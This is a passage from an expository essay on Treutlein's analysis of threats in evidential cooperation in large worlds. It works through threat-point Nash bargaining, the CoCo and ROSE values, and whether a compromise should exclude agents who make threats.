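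3. The Nash solution now maximizes the product of the gains over (−3, 2). The players choose (2, 5) with a probability of three quarters and (4, 4) with a probability of one quarter, which gives them 2.5 and 4.75 on average.

Treutlein reports this solution as (5.5, 2.75), the gains over the threat point. In the original payoffs, player 1 gets 2.5, less than the 3 available with no compromise.

The result depends on how destructive the threat is. If punishment still lowered player 2's payoff by one but lowered player 1's by 3 or less, the solution would remain (4, 4). If it lowered player 1's payoff by 5, player 1 would get exactly 3, and any larger reduction would make the compromise a loss for player 1. The payoffs in the table are not additively separable, but this doesn't affect the result. Raising player 2's payoff in the top right corner from 2 to 4 makes them separable and changes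 none of the solutions.

### Do threats belong in ECL?

Treutlein gives several reasons to doubt the threat point. It assumes that players can commit to an action that would hurt them, which humans often cannot do credibly. He also thinks it reasonable to assume that rational agents would refuse to give in to coercion, and so wouldn't measure their gains from an outcome that someone else had threatened. Finally, nobody in ECL makes an explicit threat.

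Treutlein leaves open whether threats matter in ECL. Nobody in ECL bargains explicitly, yet he uses bargaining theory to predict what distant agents will settle on. Threats might matter for the same reason, even though nobody makes them explicitly. He proves that the Nash solution based on the threat point is also a dependency equilibrium, so equilibrium theory doesn't rule threats out. Player 1 would accept 2.5 if refusing were evidence that player 2 will punish.

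Superrationality gives agents another reason to ignore threats, although Treutlein doesn't make this argument. Suppose each value system is player 1 as often as it is player 2, and everyone follows the same policy. Each value system then gets 3.63 on average if the agents count threats, and 4 if they ignore them. Counting threats benefits a value system only if it is player 2 more than two thirds of the time. This argument would not persuade an agent who knows that she is usually the one who can threaten.

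Refusing threats also requires a way to tell them from ordinary offers. According to *extortion beats brinksmanship but the audience matters*, extortion and trade offers differ mainly in their default point, the outcome each side takes as normal. One possible test is whether carrying out the threat would hurt the person making it. Player 2 loses 1 by punishing, whereas in Treutlein's earlier example of the forests and reefs, two players hurt a third by turning to music because each gains 3 by doing so.

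His alternative disagreement point, which allows outsiders to make efficient deals but not to punish, makes a similar distinction. In the separable version of the threat example, punishing is not part of any efficient deal, so the disagreement point is again (3, 3) and the Nash solution gives both players 4.

Some bargaining theorists have tried to design solutions that resist threats. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* starts from the CoCo value, which derives payoffs from contests in which each side maximizes its own utility minus its opponent's, so harming an opponent counts as much as helping oneself. If the players in Treutlein's example could pay each other, the CoCo value would give only 1.5 to player 1 and 6.5 to player 2.

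Treutlein suggests that future work on ECL might review the ROSE value, a bargaining solution proposed in 2022 and meant to resist threats. Its inventor proved that giving players the option to do something that only destroys others' utility does not change their payoffs. A player who could gain $10 by costing someone else $100 could still expect about $10 for refraining, but not a large part of the $100.

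The ROSE value has two limits that matter for ECL. It protects less well against conditional threats, in which a player promises to punish only certain actions, because these are hard to distinguish from conditional rewards. Some games also have several ROSE solutions. Its inventor tentatively suggests another round of bargaining over which one to use, but agents who can't communicate would all have to guess the same answer.

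### Does it help to leave a threatener out?

If player 1 excludes player 2 from the compromise, player 1's payoff depends on whether player 2 has really committed to punishing. If player 2 has not, they go back to serving their own goals and player 1 gets 3, which is more than the 2.5 player 1 would get under a deal based on the threat but less than the 4 from ordinary cooperation. If player 2 has committed, player 1 gets −3.

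Excluding player 2 therefore protects player 1 from bad terms but not from harm. Player 1 cares about what player 2 does, so player 2 can hurt player 1 whether or not it belongs to the compromise. Treutlein's most pessimistic definition of the core allows for this by assuming that outsiders may act in whatever way is worst for a group that excludes them.

In ECL, the threatener (player 2) also cannot observe whether a distant player 1 has given in, so player 2 can't punish only those who refuse. Punishing regardless would lower player 2's own payoff and give nobody a reason to comply. For the threat to work, player 2 would have to predict player 1's response well, which would move them from ECL towards acausal trade.

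A rule that excludes anyone capable of making threats would also leave few members, since almost any agent with resources could damage something others care about. If similar reasoners adopted the rule, they would exclude its author too. Player 1 does better by keeping player 2 in the compromise and measuring the gains from the no-threat payoffs of (3, 3). Player 2 then gets 4, more than the 3 it would get without a deal.

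The number of members matters more if the compromise measures gains from the threat point. Every newcomer that can do serious damage could then claim a share, even if, like Alice, it has nothing to offer except not doing the damage. If the compromise disregards threats, such a newcomer offers no gains and receives none, so the other members lose only the effort of finding this out.
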